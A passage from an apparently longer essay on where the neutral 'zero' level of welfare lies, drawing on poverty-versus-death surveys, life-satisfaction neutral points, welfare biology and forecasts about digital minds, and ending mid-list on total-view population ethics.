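*For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) reports a survey of nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined that they had caught a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. They then said whether they would take a drug that would give them between 1 and 40 extra years, but was so expensive that their household would live below the national poverty line for the rest of their life.

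The answers give information about a number the economists call θ (theta), the share of a year's value that poverty removes:

- θ = (*u*(not poor) − *u*(poor)) / (*u*(not poor) − *u*(dead))

If being dead counts as zero and an ordinary year is worth 1 to a person, a year in poverty is worth 1 − θ, where θ is the share of a year's value that poverty removes. Someone with *D* ordinary years left should take a drug that adds *N* years, but leaves them poor for the rest of their life, if (*D* + *N*) × (1 − θ) > *D*, or equivalently if θ < *N*/(*D* + *N*). So a person who chooses twenty years in poverty over ten ordinary ones thinks that poverty removes less than half of a year's value. By varying the offers, Decerf and colleagues could estimate how many people have a θ below any given level.

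Across all responses, the median θ was 0.95 and the mean was 0.71. In the second wave of the survey, the median was above the level tested by the most generous offer, 40 extra years for someone with 4 left. This implies that more than half would rather live 4 years as they are than 44 in poverty. Questions in which the drug halved the household's income gave lower bounds for θ, mostly a little above 0.5. Decerf and colleagues conclude that θ is plausibly between 0.5 and 1, and suggest the midpoint, 0.75, as a benchmark. At 0.75, a year in poverty is worth a quarter of a year out of poverty, and 1.33 years in poverty are as bad as losing a year of life.

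That would put poor lives above the zero level, but the method could not have put them below it. Decerf and colleagues assume that poverty is never worse than death, because governments can hardly make policy on the assumption that a poor person's death is an improvement. They therefore set θ at 1 for any respondent who said that life in poverty was not worth living and never accepted the drug. Suppose half of the respondents have a θ of 0.5, and the other half, who think poverty is much worse than death, have a θ of 1.6. The true mean is 1.05, so a poor year has negative value on average. Capping the second group at 1 lowers the survey's mean to 0.75.

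The other limit is that "poor" means something different in each country. The American poverty line in the survey is about $35 per person per day, and the Nigerian one is $2.60, after adjusting for price differences. Yet Americans think worse of their kind of poverty than Nigerians do of theirs, with a mean θ of 0.70 and 0.74 in the two American waves and 0.56 in Nigeria. If respondents were judging how good life is at a given income, Americans should think much better of American poverty than Nigerians do of Nigerian poverty.

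From that pattern, I would guess that the answers mostly measure how much people dread losing the life they are used to, a loss that people born poor haven't suffered. The sample also contained few of the poorest people, since it came from internet users. In Nigeria, 73% of respondents had a university education, compared with 9% of the population. Decerf and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for education and got nearly the same results, but reweighting can't supply the views of people who are never online.

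One question came closer to asking about whole lives. Respondents said whether most people in their country would choose a life spent entirely in poverty that ends at 75 or a life free from poverty that ends at 50. Two-thirds picked the shorter life. This implies that they think poverty removes more than a third of the value of a year of life, but poor lives could still be well above zero.

### Where a life becomes neutral on a scale from 0 to 10

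In life satisfaction surveys, people rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10. The scale has no defined neutral point, so some researchers have asked people which number represents a neutral life. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects the results.

| What the question was about | Sample | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
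| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| Trading length of life against quality | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
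| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The average of 2.82 combines answers to different questions, most of which concern whether to go on living, not whether a whole life is good. The question about non-existence comes closest to measuring the zero level, but it produced almost the same answer as the question about dying, so respondents may not have noticed the difference.

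For poor countries, the choice of neutral point can determine whether an average life counts as worth living. Plant, McGuire and Dupret give Rwanda's average life satisfaction as about 3. Sixty years at that level are worth 146 points if the neutral point is 0.56, 28 points if it is 2.54, and −138 points if it is 5.30.

The number of people with bad lives also depends on where the neutral point lies. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, an online post, combines survey data from 142 countries that hold 95% of the world's population. It assumes a neutral point of 0.949, a compromise between the low figure from Ghana and Kenya and a range of 1 to 2 for the UK, and estimates that 6.4% of people were below it in 2020. Mean life satisfaction was 5.14, with a standard deviation of 2.62. A bell curve with these values would put about 19% of people below 2.82 and nearly half below 5.

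More surveys would narrow some of these gaps, but Dupret and Plant argue that the right neutral point also depends on what well-being is. A hedonist should measure happiness instead of satisfaction, and the natural neutral point on a happiness scale is 5, where a person is neither happy nor unhappy. If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, people can perhaps decide for themselves what score makes life worth continuing. Putting the neutral point at 0 is hard to defend on either view, because then even a life of constant agony could not be bad.

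Averaging the scores is also open to some doubt. Critics discussed in Fabian (2024) point out that the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 5 to 6. Unequal steps wouldn't affect whether one person is above the neutral point, but they would affect whether the people above it make up for those below.

### Contented villages with very little money

National surveys usually find that people in poor countries are less satisfied with their lives. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) cites Gallup World Poll figures in which no country with a GDP per person under $4,500 averaged above 5.5 out of 10. It compares these with its own 2,966 interviews at 19 sites where people live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Interviewers asked household heads, in the local language, how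 satisfied they were with their lives from 0 to 10.

The average across the sites was 6.8, although most had an estimated cash income of less than $1,000 per person a year. Four sites averaged more than 8, about as high as the richest countries. The lowest average was 5.1, among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, whose household goods from the market were worth about $4 per person. Mongolians in China's Ordos Desert had about a thousand times as much and scored only 5.3, while Tuareg people in Algeria, with $24 each, scored 6.9. Household wealth explained about 5% of the variation between individuals, and wealth and village together explained 35%.

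Every site's average is above six of the eight neutral points in the table. But if the neutral point is 5.30, the farmers in Chiredzi are slightly below it on average, as are the Bassari villagers in Senegal, who averaged 5.2.

The comparison with Gallup exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible lives, and the satisfaction question that Galbraith and colleagues used tends to produce higher scores, by a full point in one recent comparison. Some respondents seldom rate things with numbers, so interviewers at some sites had them point to a place on a line. Average scores at those sites were similar to those at the others. *Happy without money*, an earlier study of barely monetised communities in two countries, found that three separate measures of well-being agreed, which makes it less likely that the high scores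 come from one badly understood question.

A more serious problem is that these villagers are less poor than their cash incomes suggest. Galbraith and colleagues estimated income from the market value of goods such as motorbikes and cooking pots, and left out livestock and home-made tools. They cite a study of similar communities in which adults earned about $590 a year from wages and business, but about $2,170 once the researchers counted crops, animals and forest products. Galbraith's team also chose the sites to study local knowledge of climate change, not to find populations at subsistence in Malthus's sense. So the interviews are good evidence that people can be satisfied with very little money, but much weaker evidence about people who have only just enough of everything.

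### Neutral incomes from a formula

Economists can also calculate a neutral income without asking anybody whether life is good. They start from the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists then spread this sum over the years a person can expect to live, discounting later years, to get a value for one year.

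To get from there to a neutral income, one has to assume how welfare rises with income. A common choice is the logarithm:

- welfare in a year = ln(income) − *k*

Welfare is zero when income is e^*k*, so the zero level depends on the constant *k*. For someone who earns $30,000, an extra dollar adds 1/30,000 of a unit of welfare. If she values an extra year of life at $90,000, that year must be worth 3 units. So ln(30,000) − *k* = 3, which makes *k* about 7.3 and the neutral income, e^*k*, about $1,500 a year.

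| Value she puts on a year of life | *k* | Neutral income per year |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 8.3 | $4,060 |
| $90,000 | 7.3 | $1,490 |
| $150,000 | 5.3 | $200 |
| $280,000 | 1.0 | $2.65 |

The last row is the realistic one for the United States, where Decerf and colleagues put the value of a statistical life between $5 million and $15 million. With their assumptions about discounting and the risk of death, $5 million comes to about $280,000 per year of life. The neutral income is then less than a cent a day. Anyone that poor would starve, so on this calculation everyone who stays alive has a life worth living.

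This conclusion is unreliable because the data come from people with ordinary incomes deciding about small risks, and the logarithm extrapolates from their choices to incomes at which nobody lives. Other curves fall more steeply as people get poor. The steepness depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to have more in some years and less in others. The logarithm corresponds to an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is 0.3, the lowest value Decerf and colleagues consider, the same $5 million implies a neutral income of about $21 a day, just under the average income of poor Americans. θ ranges from 0.04 to 0.94 across the combinations they try, and they reasonably conclude that this range is too wide to be useful.

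We can also work backwards from the survey's θ to a neutral income. The typical poor American has $24 a day and the typical American who isn't poor has $78. With a logarithmic curve and a θ of 0.74, the neutral income is about $16 a day. The same method with Nigeria's θ of 0.56 gives less than $1.30 a day, about half the typical poor Nigerian's income. An American may need more to take part in the life around her, but it is hard to believe she needs twelve times as much for her life to be worth living. This is another reason to think the respondents were judging a loss.

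### Health states worse than death

Unlike the poverty survey, some health studies allow for lives below zero. Health economists often rate conditions on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. They ask members of the public how much time in a condition they would exchange for fewer healthy years. Some conditions get negative ratings because people say they would rather be dead than live with them.

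People who have these conditions often disagree with the public's ratings. Plant and colleagues cite a study of elderly Swedes, 1.8% of whom had health problems that fall below zero on those ratings. Of these, 45% said they were happy or fairly happy. The other 55% said they were not happy, which needn't mean that their lives were worse than nothing. These figures give some support to the view that lives can fall below zero, but they also suggest that healthy people are poor judges of which ones do. People with good incomes may make similar mistakes when they imagine being poor.

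### Adding up moments of feeling

A hedonist would prefer to know how people feel from hour to hour. In *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, the philosopher Marsh (2014) mentions a study that asked participants about their emotions at random times and found that, on average, they had negative emotions more than a third of the time. He also cites a finding that 24% of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, do not report more positive than negative experiences in an average day.

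Counting hours isn't enough to find the zero level, because some feelings are stronger than others. Suppose a person is awake for 16 hours, feels bad for 5.5 of them and feels good for the rest. If the good and bad hours are equally intense, the day is worth 10.5 − 5.5 = 5. If the bad hours are twice as intense, it is worth 10.5 − 11 = −0.5. Researchers would need to measure intensity on a scale with a true zero, in poor villages as well as in rich countries.

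### Adaptation

People get used to misfortune. According to the research Marsh reviews, car accident victims who become paraplegic are often happy again after a year, and most bad events stop affecting people's mood within about three months. A villager who rates her life at 7 may have got used to hunger, illness and the deaths of relatives.

Her score may be misleading for this reason, depending on what well-being is. If she really feels content, a hedonist should say that adaptation has made her life better. An objective-list theorist can say that she has still lost her health and her family, and that her contentment hides the loss. Marsh leans towards the objective-list view and notes that many of us are uneasy about the idea of happy victims of poverty.

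Adaptation affects the poverty survey in the opposite direction. People tend to overestimate how long a loss will hurt, so respondents who weren't poor probably overestimated how bad poverty would be for them. The public may have made the same mistake about the Swedes' illnesses. Such mistakes would explain much of why people in these conditions rate their lives more highly than outsiders predict. People also get used to good things, such as winning a lottery, and may take many of them for granted when they rate their lives.

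### The will to survive

Marsh quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who argues that evolution put overwhelming pressure on our ancestors to judge their own lives valuable, because creatures who did so left more offspring. They would have made this judgement whether or not it was true.

If that is right, answers about when life is worse than dying will put the neutral point too low. The British surveys are consistent with this. One group said that life stops being worth living at 1.26, while another put the balance between satisfaction and dissatisfaction at 5.30. So people apparently want to go on with lives they would call mostly dissatisfying, though this might also be because they have children to look after or expect things to improve. A strong fear of death would also make people pay a lot to avoid small risks, which raises the value of a statistical life and lowers the neutral income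 that economists calculate from it.

A will to survive doesn't explain the poverty survey as well, because it should have led respondents to take the drug, yet more than half turned down even 40 extra years. Perhaps they think poverty is bad enough to refuse those years. But they lost nothing by refusing in a survey, and a patient who actually had four years to live might choose differently.

### Judging one's own life

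People may also be mistaken about how their lives are going for reasons other than a wish to survive. Marsh points to selective memory, which Ryberg also mentions, and to our tendency to think misfortunes happen for a reason. We also compare ourselves with the people around us, and most of us think we are happier than they are. Haybron, whose work Marsh draws on, adds that we often fail to notice moods such as anxiety while we have them.

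Benatar uses some of the same evidence to argue that all lives are bad, separately from his argument about the asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Marsh thinks he goes too far. If we would believe our lives were good even if they were bad, our belief is poor evidence that they are good, but it may still be true. Similarly, people in a perfect simulation would believe they were in the real world, but this doesn't show that we are in a simulation. Benatar also says that most desires go unsatisfied, since billions of people want to be richer, cleverer or better looking. Marsh replies with an equally long list of things that billions of people want and get, such as time with their families, conversation and good meals.

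Marsh suggests that many lives are either very hard to assess or a thorough mixture of good and bad. On this moderate view, it is hard to tell whether a large, poor population is above or below zero. Self-reports can still be useful for comparisons. If everybody overrates their life by about two points, the villages with the highest scores are still probably the happiest. But the same error could make many lives that are below zero appear to be above it.

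On balance, the interviews make it likely that most of the poor adults whom Galbraith and colleagues met have lives worth living, unless the neutral point is near the middle of the scale. The evidence is much less clear for a hedonist who puts it there.

### People who did not live to answer

These surveys all questioned survivors. A commenter on the online post *What is a neutral life like* points out that researchers rarely sample people who are in the last months of life or too ill to answer, and that they miss babies and small children. In poor societies, the most important omission is children who died. Even if adults describe their own lives accurately, their answers may give a false picture of how life goes for everyone who is born.

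Suppose that 30 of every 100 children in a village die young after a painful illness, and that each of these short lives is worth −1. If the 70 survivors have lives worth 20 each, the total is 1,400 − 30 = 1,370, and the average life is still clearly good. If the survivors' lives are worth only 0.4 each, the total is 28 − 30 = −2. Every adult in the village could then truthfully tell an interviewer that their life was worth living, even though the average life there was not. Nobody has asked such children whether they were mostly happy before they fell ill, and the result would be different if they were.

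How much this matters at subsistence depends on what keeps the population from growing. If couples have many children, it must be mainly early deaths that keep the population stable. More children grow up where people marry late and have few, so the adults' answers represent a larger share of the lives that began.

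## Does selection keep welfare above zero?

In most animal species, nearly all the young die early. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs at a time, and an eastern oyster releases at least half a million. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng asked whether such animals' lives are good for them on balance. A similar question arises about digital workers, because the competition that determines which of them survive may not tend to make their lives good.

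In one of Ng's examples, each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive. A survivor's life is worth 2 and the life of one that dies early is worth −1, so the ten lives total 6 − 7 = −1. If the population were stable, only one of the ten would survive, and the total would be 2 − 9 = −7. If each adult instead had two offspring and one survived, the total would be 2 − 1 = +1. Both stable populations are at subsistence, but only the second has average welfare above zero.

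The example assumes that animals who die young have bad lives. Ng thinks they usually do, because most starve or are killed by predators before they get a chance to mate. He also gives an evolutionary argument.

### Why failure hurts

Ng thinks feelings evolved because genes can't specify the right response to every situation. It takes fewer resources to give an animal a mind that can choose, and to make eating pleasant and injury painful, than to build in a response to each one. This doesn't yet explain why starving hurts, because an animal would also look for food if starving were mildly pleasant and eating were wonderful.

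His explanation is that feelings use up energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. To illustrate, suppose the resources a feeling uses equal the square of its intensity, and an animal needs a gap of 10 units between how success and failure feel to motivate it. Feelings of +15 and +5 use 225 + 25 = 250 units of resources. Feelings of +10 and 0 use 100, and feelings of +5 and −5 use 50. The gap uses the fewest resources when neutral is in the middle, which makes failure unpleasant.

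When failures outnumber successes, making failure painful takes more resources, because more animals have to feel the pain. Evolution therefore makes each failure less painful than each success is pleasurable. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. He still concluded that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment, a claim he named the Buddhist Premise.

### An error in the proof

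Many writers on wild animals relied on that conclusion. More than twenty years later, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) found that it doesn't follow from the model.

Let *f*(*C*) be the amount of feeling, good or bad, that an amount of resources *C* produces. There are *n* failures for every success. Each success uses *C*ₑ on enjoyment and each failure uses *C*ₛ on suffering. Evolution makes *f*(*C*ₑ) + *f*(*C*ₛ) as large as possible for a given total cost *C*ₑ + *n* × *C*ₛ. At the best allocation,

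- *n* × *f*′(*C*ₑ) = *f*′(*C*ₛ)

where *f*′ is the extra feeling from a little more resources. In the original proof, it was enough that *f* has diminishing returns. But total suffering, *n* × *f*(*C*ₛ), exceeds enjoyment, *f*(*C*ₑ), only if *f*(*C*ₛ) × *f*′(*C*ₛ) is greater than *f*(*C*ₑ) × *f*′(*C*ₑ). Each of these products is half the slope of *f* squared. Since *C*ₛ is smaller than *C*ₑ, suffering is sure to predominate if the square of *f* also has diminishing returns, which is a stronger condition.

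The difference is large. Suppose there are eight failures for every success, and feeling rises with some power of the resources spent on it. If we set the suffering of one failure at 1, the model gives these results:

| Feeling rises with | Enjoyment of one success | Total suffering of eight failures |
|---|---|---|
| the fourth root of resources | 2 | 8 |
| the square root of resources | 8 | 8 |
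| resources to the power ¾ | 512 | 8 |

All three functions have diminishing returns, as Ng had assumed. Nobody knows which row, if any, resembles real animals.

Groff and Ng think a logarithm may be the most plausible function, because perception often works that way. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as between lines of 100 and 110. With a logarithm, whether enjoyment exceeds suffering depends on the resources each animal has for feelings. In the simplest version, again with eight failures per success, 1 unit of resources per animal produces 2.2 units of enjoyment and 0.9 of suffering, while 3 units produce 2.9 and 6.5. If more resources mean more intense experience, animals with more intense feelings may have worse lives. But a bigger brain might need more resources to produce the same feeling, and feelings might be limited by how much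 they distract the animal instead of how much energy they use.

They conclude that we can't tell from evolutionary theory alone whether suffering or enjoyment predominates in nature. This seems right, and the uncertainty may be greater than they suggest, because the model assumes that a state that uses no resources is neutral. If a calm, uneventful hour is actually slightly pleasant, a long-lived animal has thousands of good hours that the model counts as zero.

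The model offers little reassurance about digital minds either. Its fairness between species holds only after evolution has adjusted the strength of feelings to the rate of failure. Suppose a mind feels +5 when it succeeds and −5 when it fails because its ancestors succeeded half the time. If an employer tries out nine copies of this mind for every job and keeps one, their total welfare is 5 − 40 = −35. Selection would weaken the pain of failure only if that pain used resources the lineage could have used better elsewhere.

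### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2005) give a different account in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, where they treat happiness as a tool for comparing options. In their example, a hunter-gatherer deciding where to look for fruit chooses the option she expects to make her happiest. Her brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and she can't distinguish two options if their expected happiness is too close.

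Selection therefore favours using the limited range where it helps most. In the model's solution, happiness jumps from the bottom of the range to the top at a single threshold, the amount of fruit she should expect from the best available choice. The threshold moves as her prospects change. If last season's harvest is the best predictor of this season's, she is happy when she gathers more than she did last season. If her neighbours have had the same weather, she is happy when she gathers more than they do. When both kinds of information are useful, she compares her own improvement with theirs.

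Once she has learned to choose well, only luck determines whether she beats the threshold. If good and bad luck are equally likely, she spends half her time at the top of the range and half at the bottom, however much fruit there is. A fall in income to subsistence would therefore hurt only while income was falling. This fits the evidence that people adapt to misfortune, and it's a reason not to assume that poor minds must be unhappy.

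Rayo and Becker's model determines how far apart success and failure feel, but not where either lies relative to zero, so it doesn't show that average welfare would be above zero. They set the bottom of the range of feelings at 0 and the top at 1 for convenience, and their results don't depend on these numbers. Suppose the feelings of someone choosing which trees to climb average out at the middle of the range. If the true range is from −1 to +3, her average is +1. If it is from −3 to +1, her average is −1. She climbs the same trees in either case, because adding the same amount to every feeling doesn't change which option feels best.

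An appendix to the paper assumes that one level of happiness is best for the body and that moving away from it in either direction is harmful. Average happiness then settles at that level. But the model takes the level as given, and it might be mildly pleasant or mildly tense.

Zero would matter for selection if minds could choose to feel nothing, for example by switching themselves off painlessly. Minds whose welfare ranged from −3 to +1 might do so, and minds whose welfare ranged from −1 to +3 would replace them. But selection could also favour minds like Armstrong's unhappy uploads, who would stay switched on. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, hold that natural selection shaped emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that increase relative reproductive success. If they are right, selection would favour one of these two kinds of mind over the other only if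 it left more descendants.

### Happier workers

Employers have a more direct reason to care about happiness if happy workers produce more. In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), Oswald, Proto and Sgroi report experiments in which they paid participants for each set of two-digit numbers they added correctly. They first tried to make some randomly chosen participants happier, for example with a comedy clip or free chocolate, fruit and drinks. Those participants were about 12% more productive. In a further study without random assignment, participants who had suffered a bereavement or illness in the family were less happy and less productive.

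Happiness may also raise productivity outside laboratories. Bellet, De Neve and Ward studied telephone sales staff in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2023). They used changes in mood caused by the weather workers could see from their desks, and found that happier staff sold more, mainly because they turned more of their calls into sales.

Suppose an em lawyer costs 12 a day to run and produces work worth 12. If cheering her up raises her output by 12%, to 13.44, her employer gains as long as cheering her up costs less than 1.44 a day. Once every employer does the same, the cost of keeping her cheerful becomes part of the subsistence level, like the cost of the rest she needs to avoid mistakes. The experiments also suggest that the most productive mood is better than people's usual mood, at least for short spells of arithmetic. So if people's usual mood is above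 zero, the most productive one probably is too.

This is good evidence for ems that closely resemble us, but it has limits. The laboratory experiments compared happier people with people in their ordinary mood, not with people who were afraid of losing everything, so they don't answer Caplan's worry about threats. They also lasted less than a day, and a comedy clip every morning would soon lose its effect. (With ems, an employer could start every copy in a good mood, as in Alexander's holiday example.)

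The link between mood and productivity may not exist in other kinds of mind. Cheerful people might add more accurately because they worry less, in which case cheerfulness would not help a mind that never worries. Even among humans, the effect shows only that employers can profit from some improvement in workers' mood, and the most profitable level may be well below what a good life requires.

### Minds designed for a job

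In people, being productive, wanting to go on existing and having a life that feels good usually go together, but a designer of minds can separate them. Four invented designs for a digital clerk illustrate this.

| Design | Output per day | Wants to continue | Felt welfare per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 12 | yes | +1 |
| Blank | 12 | yes | 0 |
| Anxious | 12 | yes | −1 |
| Easy-going | 12 | doesn't mind | +2 |

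An employer who looks only at output has no reason to prefer any of them. If the law requires a mind's consent before anyone runs it, the easy-going clerk, who has the best life, may be the least reliable source of copies, while the anxious clerk would consent every time.

Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems, gives a more concrete example. The system receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns to maximize the total. Suppose a task always takes 100 steps, and the reward is +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. Adding 10 to both rewards (making them +11 and +9) doesn't change the best strategy. If the system can finish early, however, the extra 10 can lead it to prolong the task, and a penalty for every step can lead it to finish sooner. Nobody knows whether such numbers correspond to anything a system feels. If they did, an employer who wanted the task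 done quickly would have a reason to use penalties, even though they would make the work unpleasant for the system.

Digital copying also weakens selection in one respect. Natural selection requires variation, which arises because biological offspring differ from their parents. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, so the trillionth copy of a clerk can be identical to the first. If the first clerk had a good life because its designer cared about its welfare, the copies could keep that good life for a very long time. Competition would then act only between designs, and a profitable design that gave the clerk a bad life would last just as long.

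### Good feelings at little cost

Evolution may have given us a misleading idea of how hard it is to produce happiness. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, points out that an animal loses far more offspring from a fatal injury than it gains from a single sexual encounter, so we should expect the worst pains to be stronger than the best pleasures. But this difference reflects the problems that feelings helped our ancestors solve, which a mind designed purely for pleasure or purely for pain would not need to solve. Without a reason to think otherwise, Shulman expects a unit of energy to produce as much pleasure in a mind designed for pleasure as pain in a mind designed for pain.

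A commenter on Shulman's post objected that a body can be broken in many more ways than it can be healthy, so we should expect painful states to be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage because it was useful, and that designers needn't do the same. Knutsson (2017) accepts that future beings could feel far more pleasure and pain than humans can, but disputes the claim that the two are equally efficient.

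Some people doubt that the welfare scale has a positive half. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a view on which we act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs, and there is no pleasure beyond complete contentment. On this view, a perfect designer could raise a worker's welfare to zero but never above it. Most hedonists would reject this, since enjoying a joke seems better than having no complaints.

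Equal efficiency of pleasure and pain wouldn't be enough to make workers happy. In the earlier example, the two took the same resources, but the most efficient way to motivate an animal was still +5 for success and −5 for failure. Giving a worker +15 and +5 instead would take five times the resources. How much this matters depends on how much feelings use compared with everything else the worker needs. If they take up a billionth of its computing, five times as much is still almost nothing.

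Making digital minds happy may well take few resources. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* mentions that virtual goods probably take little to provide, and that digital minds needn't get bored with their pleasures or require higher status than others to be happy. Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence could then be enough for pleasure to outweigh pain, because a small share of resources would produce so much pleasure.

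### Nobody has to supply them

Competition has failed to produce a cheap improvement in the welfare of factory-farmed animals. Ng suggests that giving overcrowded chickens and pigs 50% more space might greatly reduce their suffering and raise the price of meat only slightly. A farmer who does this alone has higher costs than his rivals. If the law requires every farmer to do it, they all raise their prices a little, and after a period of adjustment none of them is worse off.

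Digital workers could be in the same position as the chickens. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez and the AI welfare researcher Robert Long discuss how far this comparison holds. Rodriguez worries that we may not discover that AI systems have feelings until they are deeply embedded in the economy. By then, many businesses would have a reason to resist change.

Suffering might also be part of how some useful programs work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes a hypothetical advanced AI running programs that resemble the ones behind pain in our brains, and warns that "profit and power may take precedence over pity". It gives a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. That estimate deliberately leaves out happiness, so it doesn't measure whether life in space would be good on balance.

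Shulman's argument is about how many resources happiness requires, while the factory farm example is about who has a reason to provide them, so both points could be true. If happiness required a lot of resources, competition would remove it even where people wanted it, but if it requires few, it can survive wherever an owner, a customer or a government insists on it. Where nobody does, the workers' welfare depends on which design happened to be profitable, and it could be above or below zero.

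Customers' preferences are an uncertain safeguard for the welfare of digital minds. Someone who rents a digital companion will probably prefer one that seems happy, which gives the company a reason to make it seem happy. But the customer can observe only how the companion behaves, so one that acts cheerful may rent for the same price whether or not it is happy.

### What forecasters expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people about computer systems with subjective experience. The group included researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. Their median estimate of the probability that such minds are possible at all was 90%. The median probabilities that someone will have created one were:

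| By | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants thought that the first digital minds would most likely be AI systems built by machine learning, not copies of brains. They then forecast what would follow if such a system existed by 2040. The median estimates suggest that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Capacity measures how much welfare is at stake, not how well things go. If a human life can be worth anything from −10 to +10, the total welfare of a population with this capacity could be from −10 billion to +10 billion.

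Opinion was divided on whether total welfare would be positive, but leaned slightly towards yes. Optimists expected people to design digital minds for well-being, or the minds to modify themselves for it. Pessimists expected designers to neglect welfare and users to mistreat the systems, and some worried about suffering during training.

The slight lean is weak evidence. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Experts forecasting net welfare also have to decide for themselves where zero lies, so two who expect the same future could give answers with opposite signs.

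More recently, Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities combined guesses about what people will use digital minds for with projections of how many computer chips will be available, in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). Both methods suggest that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though plausible figures span several orders of magnitude.

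These forecasts don't describe a population at subsistence, because Shiller expects the number of digital minds to be limited mainly by demand for them, not by computing capacity. In his median scenario, most are companions, personal secretaries and game characters, which exist because customers like having them, not because they copy themselves. In less likely scenarios with much larger numbers, many replace office workers, which is closer to the economy Hanson describes.

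Shiller counts systems by traits that anyone can observe, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, and leaves open whether the systems feel anything. He scores each of five traits from 1 to 3 and squares the total to compare how "minded" two systems are. A system with a total of 10 counts about twice as much as one with a total of 7. The scores are useful for predicting which systems people will treat as minds. But they are always positive, and a tormented companion and a delighted one with the same traits would get the same score.

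### Looking for zero in a machine

Research on the welfare of existing AI systems is at an early stage. According to Caviola and Saad, by 2025 Anthropic had carried out welfare assessments, published them with a model's technical description, and started a research programme on AI welfare. At the time, they knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current methods might produce digital minds. Shiller thinks that present systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

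Even if a future system does have feelings, asking it may not reveal whether its life is above zero, because developers train its answers along with the rest of its behaviour. A company could train the same system to call itself delighted, miserable or incapable of feeling. Most of the experts in the survey expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim that they have experiences. They also expected a minority of unconscious systems to make this claim and a minority of conscious ones to deny it.

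Researchers could instead watch what the system chooses. If it regularly picks a task over doing nothing, it seems to prefer working to being idle. This is more informative than a choice between two tasks, because doing nothing might be close to neutral. However, an idle system might be bored or anxious, or it might have learned to accept work whatever the work is like. A system could also truly want to carry on without having a good life.

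Similar problems arise with animals, but researchers have more evidence about them. *Can positive welfare counterbalance negative and can net welfare be assessed?* (2023) recommends combining observations of behaviour, physical measurements such as levels of the hormone oxytocin, and experiments on what animals will work for. We can interpret these measurements partly because other mammals have bodies and brains like ours. For example, we can interpret a rise in a sheep's oxytocin because we know something about what accompanies it in people. A language model has no hormones, and we don't know which of its internal states, if any, would play the same role.

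So neither the models of selection nor the research on AI systems can currently show where the zero level lies for a digital mind. Researchers have the best prospects with a recent copy of a human brain, because they could compare its reports and brain activity with those of the original person, and would then face only the difficulties they already have with people. With a mind designed from scratch, they might be able to show that one version prefers its work more strongly than another does. But a designer willing to pay for her workers to have good lives could choose the better version and still not know whether either was worth creating.

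## How each theory judges the same population at subsistence

Even if the designer knew exactly where the zero level lies, she and her colleagues might still disagree about whether a large population at subsistence makes the world better, because their theories count the same lives differently. We can compare the theories using a larger version of the invented economy, in which people share 1,000,000 units of income equally, however many of them there are. As before, someone with income *y* has lifetime welfare ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the neutral income, now set to 1.

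### Three cases on the total view

Adding one person to a population of *N* adds her own welfare, ln(*y*), but her share of the income comes from everybody else. Each of the others loses about 1/*N* of their income, which lowers their welfare by 1/*N*, so together they lose 1 unit at any population size.

On the total view, adding people is therefore an improvement as long as ln(*y*) is greater than 1. (Calculus gives the same answer, since the derivative of *N* × ln(1,000,000/*N*) is ln(1,000,000/*N*) − 1.) Total welfare is highest at an income of *e* × *z*, or about 2.72, when about 367,900 people have a welfare of 1 each.

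If nobody limits the population, income settles at the subsistence level, *s*. There are three cases:

- If *s* is below *z*, everyone's life is bad for them, and the world is worse than an empty one.
- If *s* is between *z* and *e* × *z*, everyone's life is worth living, but the economy is overpopulated, because fewer people would have more welfare in total.
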